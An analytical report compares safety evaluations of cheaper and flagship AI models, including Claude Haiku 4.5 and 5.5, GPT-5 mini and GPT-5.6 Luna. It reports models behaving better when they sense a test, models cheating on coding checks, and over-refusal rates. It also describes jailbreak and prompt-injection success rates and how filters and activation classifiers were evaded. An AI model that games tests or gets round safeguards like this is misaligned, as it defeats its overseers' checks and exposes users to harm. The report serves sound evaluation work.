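The evidence on how much better models behave when they suspect a test comes from larger Claude models, not Haiku. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi argued that awareness explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, since it also behaved better in situations that looked just like ordinary use. Anthropic tested this more directly on Opus 4.6, a flagship of early 2026, by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. Certain kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. If Haiku 4.5 was similar, its large improvement over Haiku 3.5 is probably real, but its small lead over Sonnet 4.5 could easily disappear without test awareness.

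Nobody did that experiment on Haiku 4.5. Anthropic examined the internals of Sonnet 4.5 but not those of Haiku, because it wanted to concentrate that work on its most capable models, and it describes Haiku's whole alignment assessment as "somewhat lighter-weight". Part of its confidence in Haiku came from the model's resemblance to Sonnet. This is a reasonable use of limited research time, but it is awkward to call Haiku the safest model in the range after examining it less closely than Sonnet. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

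The results on cheating in coding tasks are harder to dismiss as good behavior put on for a test, since these models cheated quite freely in tests. On problems that tempt a model to pass the visible checks without solving the task, Haiku 4.5 cheated 6% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 1%, Opus 4.1 14% and Haiku 3.5 60%. On impossible tasks, where the honest response is to give up, Haiku 4.5 cheated 30% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 53% and Opus 4.1 80%. With an explicit instruction not to cheat, those rates fell to 23% for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.5 and 45% for Opus 4.1.

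Opus 4.1 looks terrible here, but Anthropic had picked many of the tempting problems because Opus 4.1 and other earlier models had cheated on them, so its 14% is not a fair comparison. Between the two newer models the result depends on the test. (Newer Claude models have cheating rates of their own, which belong with the evidence on agents.)

Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, its mid-tier model of June 2026, was less aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models, so its smaller models don't always behave better. Haiku 4.5 probably did well more because it was the newest model in the range than because it was the smallest.

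### Why Haiku had lighter safeguards

Anthropic called Haiku 4.5 its safest model but released it with fewer protections than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, because the protections depended on what a model could do if misused. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASL). Each level was a package of safeguards, and a model needed the stricter package once its abilities reached a set threshold. Haiku 4.5 was released under ASL-2 and the other two models under ASL-3.

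At ASL-2, Anthropic relied mainly on training a model to refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, and it secured the model against opportunistic theft. ASL-3, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, added classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added a bounty for reporting universal jailbreaks and tighter security to keep well-resourced criminals from stealing the model's weights. These additions had a narrow purpose, so someone trying to write a scam or malware would have met much the same protections at either level.

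Anthropic assessed Haiku 4.5 with what it calls "rule-out" testing. A full assessment estimates how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Rule-out testing checks only whether the model is clearly below the threshold, so less extensive tests can be enough if the results aren't close to it. Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming sessions, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and no uplift trials, which compare how far people get with and without it.

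Anthropic used Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2, as the baseline. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below it on three of five biological tests. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, Haiku scored 0.32 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.36. Results on two long virology tasks were mixed. Haiku scored 0.76 on one, above Sonnet 4's 0.60 and not far below Opus 4.1's 0.85, but only 0.17 on the other, where Sonnet 4 scored 0.58. Anthropic took the low score as a sign that Haiku wasn't reliably good at designing genetic sequences.

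The autonomy test was a set of difficult software problems. Haiku solved 36.6% of them, below the 50% threshold. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. Haiku solved 15 of 32 security challenges, and Sonnet 4 solved 22.

Anthropic made the biological tests more demanding by including versions of Haiku trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and by reporting the snapshot with the highest scores. This reduces the risk of mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. The evaluation's weakness is that it lacks human evidence. Automated tests can show that a model knows less than Sonnet 4, but not how much a determined beginner would gain from using it. An expert's opinion would also be useful because one of Haiku's scores, 0.76, is close to Opus 4.1's.

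The decision also meant there were fewer safeguards against answers like Haiku's on smallpox. A classifier might have stopped such an answer at ASL-3, but at ASL-2 the main barrier was the model's own judgement. Anthropic argued that this was acceptable because a model too weak to give serious help does little damage when its judgement fails.

### Matching safeguards to ability in 2026

A year later that argument no longer applied to Haiku. Anthropic now distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, from CB-2, which concerns new weapons. It treats Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as CB-1 models, though the two cheaper ones have the lighter filters described earlier. In Anthropic's results on four automated tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, and below Opus 5.

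Haiku 5.5 again had only automated tests. The tests matter less this time for known weapons, because Anthropic assumed the model was dangerous and applied the filters anyway. For new weapons, Anthropic reasoned that Haiku 5.5 doesn't reach CB-2 because it is much less capable than Opus 5.5, which doesn't reach it either. That conclusion depends on the quality of the tests on Opus 5.5, which did include experts.

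Cyber safeguards vary more between tiers. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 roughly the same protections as Opus 4.7 and 4.8, reasoning that it was far less capable at hacking than Mythos 5. Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet with the cyber limits Anthropic had kept for its best models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*.

Haiku 5.5 has stricter cyber safeguards than Haiku 4.5 but lighter ones than the other recent models, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. They allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's do, and still block penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The difference in ability is large enough to justify this. With safeguards off, an early version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking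 challenges, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. (OpenAI also scales its safeguards to each model's abilities, with its own categories.)

Anthropic uses weaker models as a safeguard at the top of its range. When the classifiers that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5 flag a request, it is answered by a less capable model that Anthropic considers less dangerous on that subject. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the Opus line as a fallback for the company's premium models.

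Stricter filters also block some legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless and borderline uses, and that they trigger more often than those on Opus 5. A cheaper model may therefore do a security professional's routine task that the flagship's filters would block.

### A year on the same training

Haiku 4.5 had no successor for almost a year, until Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026. In the meantime, the company released Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and several other models. Anything Anthropic learned about safety training in those months reached the larger models first. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that Haiku 4.5 was "very much showing its age".

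In an October 2026 test, Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 and three current models control of a computer and asked them to do 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. Haiku 4.5 refused 58.9% of them, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each refused 79.5%, and Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%. Haiku 5.5's lead over the larger models amounts to three or four tasks and could be chance, but Haiku 4.5 was clearly behind all three. Haiku 5.5 also showed far fewer misaligned behaviours than Haiku 4.5, the "safest model" of 2025, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model* (Riley, 2026).

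The delay mostly affected developers. Free Claude users had Sonnet 5 as their default from June 30, 2026, according to Axios's *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026). A company running a support bot on Haiku 4.5 had no newer model at that price, and its bot keeps using Haiku 4.5 until someone changes the model name in the software. Anthropic had promised not to retire Haiku 4.5 before October 15, 2026. Haiku 5.5's lower price should speed up the switch, since the average saving is about 75%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

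The results in the two system cards are not directly comparable because the tests changed. The same model, Haiku 4.5, refused 0.02% of harmless requests in 2025 and 3.05% in 2026, when Anthropic tested it with the claude.ai system prompt. On the 2026 version, Haiku 5.5 refused 0.82% of harmless requests and responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful ones.

Haiku 5.5 did not improve on Haiku 4.5 in every area. Pogorelec notes that it did worse in longer conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API without a system prompt. A year earlier, Anthropic had promised more consistent refusals on a closely related subject. The test excluded the filters now used with the model, so fewer of these answers should reach users. Those filters don't cover self-harm or eating disorders, where Anthropic also found remaining weaknesses, and it advises developers who use the API to add their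 own safeguards.

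## The NBC News test of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini

In October 2025, NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* reported a test in which OpenAI's small models did far worse than its flagship. Reporters used one jailbreak on several OpenAI models and then asked for help with things like explosives, chemical agents, a biological weapon and a nuclear bomb.

| Model | Attempts | Jailbreak worked |
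|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | not stated | 49% |
| o4-mini | not stated | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together | 250 | 97.2% |

OpenAI released o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in April 2025. The two gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers. OpenAI released them in August, the same week as GPT-5.

The *GPT-5 mini* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes the jailbreak as publicly documented. NBC News says more generally that thousands of jailbreaks are public. It did not publish the jailbreak it used because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models.

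The reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, asking about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all of the models refused. NBC doesn't mention trying those companies' budget models, so the test compares a flagship with a budget model only for OpenAI.

A successful jailbreak didn't necessarily produce usable instructions. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC. Individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and probably wouldn't have worked together. The percentages therefore measure only how often the models failed to refuse.

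### Reaching the mini without choosing it

Many ChatGPT users ended up on a mini model without selecting it, because when they reached their GPT-5 message limit, ChatGPT continued the conversation with a mini version until the limit reset. At launch, free users got 10 GPT-5 messages every five hours and Plus subscribers got 80 every three hours, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025). By October the Plus allowance was 160.

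ChatGPT was therefore only as hard to jailbreak as GPT-5 mini, the weaker of the two models, for anyone willing to use up the free GPT-5 allowance. Someone whose dangerous request GPT-5 refused could try again on the mini later the same afternoon, and someone who wanted the mini from the start could reach it by sending ten harmless messages.

People send jailbreaks deliberately, so NBC's result is weak evidence about the risk to ordinary users who hit the usage limit. That risk depends on how GPT-5 mini handles plain requests, such as those from someone in distress, and NBC didn't test those.

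### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI's published tests do not suggest a gap this large. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system of several models. A router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which reasons at length before it answers. Both models have mini versions, and developers can also use a nano version of the reasoning model.

OpenAI tested jailbreaks by inserting known ones into harmful requests and having other models grade the answers. The table shows the percentage of safe answers. The figures for o4-mini and the open-weight models come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which was published two days before the GPT-5 card and describes the test in the same words.

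| Model | Non-violent crime | Violence | Abuse, disinformation, hate | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5, fast | 93.4% | 94.8% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.9% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 97.0% |

The three models on which NBC's jailbreak almost always worked gave safe answers at least 96% of the time here. They also scored higher than the fast version of GPT-5 in every category.

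OpenAI put the standard jailbreak scores for the mini and nano models in an appendix, but the main text compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 on biology, a subject closely related to NBC's requests. With no filters on either model, the mini did at least as well as GPT-5. On difficult prompts from testers with relevant PhDs, the mini answered safely 93.6% of the time and GPT-5 92.1%. On risky prompts resembling real traffic, the figures were 96.8% and 95.7%.

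The nano model appears in the main text mostly in tests of factual accuracy. On short factual questions without web access, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was right 55% of the time and wrong 40% of the time. GPT-5 mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, and nano was right 11% and wrong 31%, so both declined to answer more than half the questions. The older o4-mini was right about as often as GPT-5 mini (24%), but it answered nearly every question and was wrong 75% of the time. Small models can evidently be trained to decline when they don't know an answer, although refusing harmful requests under attack is a different skill.

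Most of the human testing was on the flagship, so a weakness found only in GPT-5 mini would have been easier to miss. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on campaigns to assess the reasoning version of GPT-5, including a public competition with 28,367 jailbreak attempts.

### How good scores can hide a weak spot

A jailbreak benchmark averages over many attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a benchmark contains 60 attacks, and two models perform identically on 59 of them. On the last, one model never fails and the other fails 49% of the time. Their overall scores would differ by 0.8 points, which most readers would attribute to noise. If the benchmark omitted that attack, their scores would be equal.

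Companies are also most likely to have trained their models against known jailbreaks, so a high score may not carry over to new attacks, just as Haiku 4.5's early prompt-injection scores didn't.

gpt-oss-120b gives a real example. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models with the same software and the same grader. Against gpt-oss-120b, half of the attacks never worked, and the average success rate was only 9%. One attack worked 82% of the time. GPT-5.1, a later full-size model, had an average of 29.5%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 94%. By the average, the open-weight model was the safer of the two, but someone who knew the right attack could break either.

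A US government test also found low rates with a different jailbreak. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Chinese models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American models responded to 8% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique. That figure combines all four models, so their individual rates could differ. If it is a simple average, none can have responded to more than 32% of the requests, far below the 97% NBC got from the gpt-oss models.

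GPT-5 mini does not do worse than GPT-5 under every attack. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a different attack, which failed in all 175 attempts on each of the two models, though it sometimes worked on the newer, full-size GPT-5.1 (4.2%) and GPT-5.4 (1.7%). NBC's 49% is therefore best read as a sign of a serious weakness to the jailbreak NBC used, and it is a poor estimate of how often jailbreaks in general work on GPT-5 mini.

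Smaller models may still be more likely to have some weaknesses. The two gpt-oss models differ by less than two points in every category of OpenAI's jailbreak test, but they differed more when OpenAI tested whether a user could trick them into writing a phrase that a higher-ranked instruction had forbidden. When the ban was in the system message, the larger model resisted 91.2% of the time and the smaller one 79.3%. When it was in the developer's message, the figures were 90.9% and 66.1%. OpenAI trained and released these models together, so their sizes are the most obvious explanation for the gap.

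### How much the gap proves

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 20 attempts on GPT-5. NBC doesn't say how many attempts it made on GPT-5 mini, but a success rate that rounds to 49% requires at least 35 attempts, with 17 successes. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap as large as 17 out of 35 against none out of 20 would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent, which they probably weren't, because reporters tend to reuse questions.

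The 20 refusals are weaker evidence that GPT-5 was immune. If the jailbreak had worked on 5% of attempts, NBC would still have had a 36% chance of seeing no successes in 20 attempts. The results do make a success rate above about 14% unlikely.

The choice of attack may have favoured GPT-5. If the reporters found their jailbreak by trying prompts until one worked on a weaker model, they picked an attack suited to the weaker models. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute reported several jailbreaks that overcame the refusals of GPT-5's reasoning model, including one that also got past all the filters. A fairer comparison would give attackers equal time on each model and let them adapt their attacks to it.

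NBC doesn't say whether it asked each model the same questions, which would matter because the subjects varied widely, from defrauding a bank to making poison. It also doesn't explain how it graded the answers. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models to give safe, general answers to some risky questions instead of refusing outright, and a strict grader could count such an answer differently from a lenient one.

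A bigger uncertainty is which models the reporters tested, because NBC doesn't say whether it used ChatGPT or the API. In the API, "GPT-5" and "GPT-5 mini" are the reasoning model and its mini. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 could be either the reasoning model or the fast model, and a free user who ran out of ordinary messages would probably get the fast model's mini. If NBC used the API, the 49% belongs to a different model from the one most people got after reaching their limit, which could have done better or worse.

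How NBC accessed the models also affects which filters were running. OpenAI monitored all traffic to the reasoning model and its mini for dangerous biology, using a classifier and a reviewing model much like those it later used with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of hard cases, the reviewing model caught 84% of the dangerous answers. If NBC used the API, both models had this protection, so the filters can't easily explain why one did so much worse. The filters would also have done little to stop answers about explosives or a nuclear bomb, because the classifier looked only for biology.

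In the app, the filters could have contributed to the gap. OpenAI says they cover the two reasoning models but doesn't mention the fast ones. The router might have sent a dangerous question to the monitored reasoning model before the limit and to a mini with no biology monitor afterwards. The protection may also have changed during the test. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. This could have led to lighter safeguards, but not necessarily.

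The other models are less useful for comparing tiers. o4-mini is the predecessor of GPT-5's reasoning mini, so the drop from 93% to 49% suggests that OpenAI's newer training made its small models harder to jailbreak. NBC didn't test o3, the larger model of o4-mini's generation, so NBC's results can't show whether o4-mini failed because of its size or its age.

The gpt-oss models came out with GPT-5 but are a separate line, and anyone running them at home does so without OpenAI's filters. NBC combined the two models' results. Only seven of the 250 attempts failed, so if each model got half of them, the jailbreak worked at least 94% of the time on both. gpt-oss-120b has nearly six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, but the extra size gave it almost no protection.

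GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are the only same-generation pair in the test with a clear gap, and the gap is probably real for that jailbreak. It could come from the mini's size, less safety work on the mini, or a difference in how the two models were set up. NBC's data can't distinguish between these causes.

### OpenAI's reply and what changed

NBC sent its findings to OpenAI after the company invited reports of vulnerabilities in August 2025. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm breaks OpenAI's usage policies and that people who do it repeatedly might be banned. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI constantly refines its models and regularly holds events to find weaknesses, but didn't name a specific fix or explain why GPT-5 mini was so much easier to trick than GPT-5.

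Account bans could deter someone who keeps trying in ChatGPT, but they don't affect people who run gpt-oss on their own machines. OpenAI acknowledged before the test that once it releases an open-weight model, it can't add protections or revoke access. Anyone who downloaded the versions NBC tested can keep using them.

OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. ChatGPT still switches subscribers on the Plus plan and the cheaper Go plan to a mini version after 160 messages in three hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Free users got unlimited text messages starting the week of August 10, 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026).

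By October, free users no longer had a flagship model from which ChatGPT could switch them to a budget one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the budget model GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for Free and Go users, and Luna also answers when they select "Think" for a harder question. ChatGPT may still switch paying users to another model when they reach a limit on the thinking modes.

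## OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI published far more about its budget model in 2026 than it had about GPT-5 mini the year before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives separate scores for three price tiers on most of its refusal tests. Sol, the flagship at the time, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. Terra cost half as much, and Luna, the budget model, cost a fifth as much. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, the previous flagship.

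### Three tiers on the same tests

OpenAI ran these tests without the models' outer safeguards. It built many of the prompts from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The table shows the share of results that OpenAI graded as safe, except in the third row, which shows how often the model answered harmless questions.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
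|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Dual-use biology requests | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless biology requests answered | 98.9% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Cyber requests from real traffic | 98.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Help with violent crime | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Gore | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| Prompt injection, connectors | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
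| Prompt injection, search and function calling | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |

The scores don't follow price. Luna did slightly better than Sol on severe biology requests and on dual-use ones, which concern work with both legitimate and harmful uses. It also answered just as many harmless biology questions, so it wasn't refusing more biology requests across the board. OpenAI's main content test has eight categories, including hate, extremism and violent crime. Luna scored above Sol in six of them, and Terra did so in seven.

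Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the extremism scores exactly match a test of 53 prompts in which Sol failed two and Luna failed one. The gore scores likewise match a test of 65 prompts in which Sol handled 46 safely and Luna handled 38. That is the flagship's biggest lead in the content test, but chance could still explain it, because the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points.

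In OpenAI's simulated long conversations about self-harm, the flagship, Sol, did worst of the three models. It broke OpenAI's policies in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 9.5% for Luna and 5.3% for Terra, the two cheaper models. GPT-5.5 had done about as badly as Sol. thezvi doubts that a perfect score would be ideal, since a model that never goes near the limits of a cautious policy may be less help to someone in danger.

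Luna scored lowest on resisting prompt injection, though not by much. All three models resisted almost every attack that came through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Stronger attacks, hidden in search results and in the output of software the model had called, succeeded 9.0% of the time against Sol, 5.4% against Terra and 10.3% against Luna. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten such attacks would succeed in 61% of cases against Sol, 43% against Terra and 66% against Luna. Terra, the middle tier, would therefore have been the best choice for reading untrusted web pages. All three did much better than the older GPT-5.4, against which attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time.

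The jailbreak test is less useful for comparing tiers. Simulated attackers adapted their approach over several messages, and OpenAI measured how often a model withstood the worst of their attempts. Its written conclusion covers only Sol, whose robustness it describes as similar to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI also calls the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test.

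### The model free users got in August

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's everyday chat model, with new versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI announced in *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety document for the update, that Plus and Pro subscribers would get Sol and that Free and Go users would get an unnamed "new default model". That model was almost certainly Luna, because the document covers only Sol and Luna, and by October OpenAI's help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the Free and Go default.

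OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because that is how most people use ChatGPT. So these results are closer than July's to what a free user gets, though the outer safeguards were again switched off. The last row is a score out of 100, not a share of safe answers.

| Test | Sol (paid default) | Luna (free default) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 91.4% | 97.4% |
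| Sexual content involving minors | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Gore | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Self-harm, challenging prompts | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Teens: sexual content | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Teens: gore | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Teens: self-harm | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Teens: eating disorders | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Teens: age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 86.5% | 85.7% |
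| HealthBench Professional | 54.0 | 44.1 |

Sol produced disallowed sexual content on 8.6% of the test prompts, more than three times Luna's 2.6%. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. It adds a filter to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. The two models' ranking on gore reversed between July and August, which is another reason not to read much into the July gap.

The teen tests, which OpenAI published for the first time with this update, show no real difference between the tiers. Eating disorder scores rose from 63.5% with the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant to about 81% with both new models, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant changes in the teen tests. The test sets must therefore be small, so a one-point gap between Sol and Luna could easily be noise.

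On simulated self-harm conversations, Sol scored 6.6 points lower and Luna 5.6 points lower than the model they replaced, which had scored 96.7%. OpenAI calls Sol's fall statistically significant, but says it saw no increase in undesirable responses in live trials. It doesn't discuss Luna's fall. OpenAI also says both models match their predecessors on prompt injection, but it gives a score only for Sol.

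Luna trailed Sol most clearly in medicine. On HealthBench Professional, which tests how well and how safely a model helps clinicians and adjusts scores for answer length, Luna scored 9.9 points below Sol in August, compared with 4.8 points in July. The gap may have grown because the low reasoning setting hurts a smaller model more, but the August models were also different versions. Luna was much closer to Sol on the general HealthBench (53.3 against 55.0), and it still beat GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 38.4 on the professional test. Free users therefore got a better medical assistant than before, but a noticeably worse one than paying users did.

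OpenAI found a similar pattern for factual errors. Luna made over 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and roughly 30% fewer on two other sets of questions. Sol made about 60% fewer on all three sets. Free users were probably at more risk from errors stated confidently than from the model answering requests it should have refused.

### How activation classifiers work

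The differences in the protections around the models are easier to see. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, but not for Luna. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. An ordinary classifier reads the words in a conversation, whereas an activation classifier reads these numbers, so it can react before the model has finished writing something harmful. As OpenAI describes it, the system works as follows:

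1. While Sol or Terra is writing, the classifier looks for internal patterns that suggest harmful content is coming.
2. If it finds one, the system stops sending the answer to the user.
3. A separate check determines whether the content really is harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks the answer. If it isn't, the answer continues.
5. Worrying conversations also go to a "safety reasoner", a model that OpenAI trained to classify dangerous answers.

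OpenAI uses this system only for higher-risk subjects. It has to train and tune a classifier for each model because activation patterns differ between them, so covering Luna would have taken extra work. OpenAI doesn't say whether that influenced its decision to leave Luna out.

All three models also have a two-stage filter like GPT-5's, in which a fast topic classifier passes conversations about cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry to the safety reasoner. Luna uses an updated version of the topic classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5. Sol and Terra also use a second classifier based on activations, and a flag from either classifier sends the conversation to the safety reasoner.

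The extra classifier matters because the safety reasoner checks only what the first stage sends it. Suppose, for illustration, that the older classifier misses 5% of dangerous conversations and the activation classifier catches four fifths of those. Then 1% of dangerous conversations with Sol and 5% with Luna would never reach the reasoner. In tests on deliberately hard cases, the complete filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology content and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber content. OpenAI doesn't break these figures down by model. If they come from Sol's version of the filter, Luna's are probably lower.

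A filter that misses a fifth of cyber cases can still stop most long attacks. OpenAI expects serious hacking to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each harmful answer had an independent 80.6% chance of being caught, fewer than one attacker in a hundred would get three in a row past the filter. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because the same trick works at every step, so OpenAI focused its testing on finding such jailbreaks.

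### The tests that only Sol took

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak didn't make the model noticeably less capable. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI added protections against that jailbreak. OpenAI reports no equivalent figures for Terra or Luna.

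The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also attacked the safeguards, with access to the safety reasoner's thinking and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't separate these results by model either, so it's unclear whether Luna's simpler filter was easier to get past.

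Only Sol went through deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model will misbehave in real use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced GPT-5.5's last answer with a new one from Sol, and used an automated grader to look for policy violations. The estimated rate for harassment, for example, was 8.6 violations per 100,000 answers. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% of answers with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, while bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

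OpenAI says it left out the other tiers because it was still expanding its use of the method. The omission matters because Luna's scores come from prompts that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and they can't be converted into a rate for ordinary conversations. OpenAI published no estimate of how often Luna, which became the free default a month later, would give a harmful answer in everyday use.

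The outside evaluations of the models themselves also covered only Sol:

- UK AISI tested its hacking skills and whether it would sabotage AI safety research. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.
- Irregular, a security company, gave it 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19.
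- SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, concluded that it could give substantial help to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.
- Apollo Research looked for strategic deception and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than with earlier models.
- METR measured its ability to complete long software tasks, but its unusually high rate of cheating made the result unreliable.

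thezvi complained that even Sol's safety report was thin by Anthropic's standards. The report on Luna was thinner still.

### Clearing Luna by inference

OpenAI rates models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. In biology and chemistry, a High rating means that a model can give a novice meaningful help with a known severe threat. In cybersecurity, it means that a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches the next level, Critical, in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High in both areas and Critical in neither. OpenAI had not previously given smaller members of a model family a High rating.

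To rule out Critical cyber ability, OpenAI had Sol spend days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol found promising bugs but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI did not run a similar check to clear Luna, reasoning that Luna is smaller and did worse on easier hacking tests, so it must be below the threshold if Sol was. OpenAI also concluded that none of the three models was Critical in biology, but Sol is the only new model included in its results on the three Critical biology tests.

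This is a sensible way to save effort when the models differ greatly in ability, as they did in hacking. On a set of hacking challenges, Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Sol solved 96.7%. Terra and Luna also trailed Sol on harder tests of turning known flaws into working attacks. A model that does poorly on the easier steps is unlikely to succeed at an attack that requires all of them.

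The order was less reliable in biology. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Terra scored highest in July, at 84.1%, and the August version of Luna scored 83.0%, also beating Sol. (Both figures count refusals as correct, to avoid underestimating a model that declined to respond.) OpenAI suspects that the July models were close to the maximum useful score, so the differences may be noise. Still, a smaller model can match or beat its flagship on a particular skill. If that skill were dangerous, people inferring the smaller model's abilities from the flagship's would miss it unless some test covered it.

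The inference also applies only to a model's capabilities. Sol's inability to break into hardened systems is good evidence that Luna can't do it either. But Sol's willingness to refuse requests or its resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence of Luna's, because a less capable model may well be easier to trick. The behavioural tests that OpenAI ran only on Sol therefore don't provide similar assurance about Luna.

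### Do the safeguards match the models' abilities?

OpenAI says it tailored the safeguards to each model's abilities and required each set to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For cybersecurity, the case for giving Luna lighter safeguards is fairly strong. In OpenAI's tests on simulated networks, the August version of Luna succeeded in 8 of 13 attack scenarios, and Sol succeeded in 10 of 12. Luna also scored below OpenAI's threshold for a High rating on a test of attacking real web applications, so its overall High rating looks cautious.

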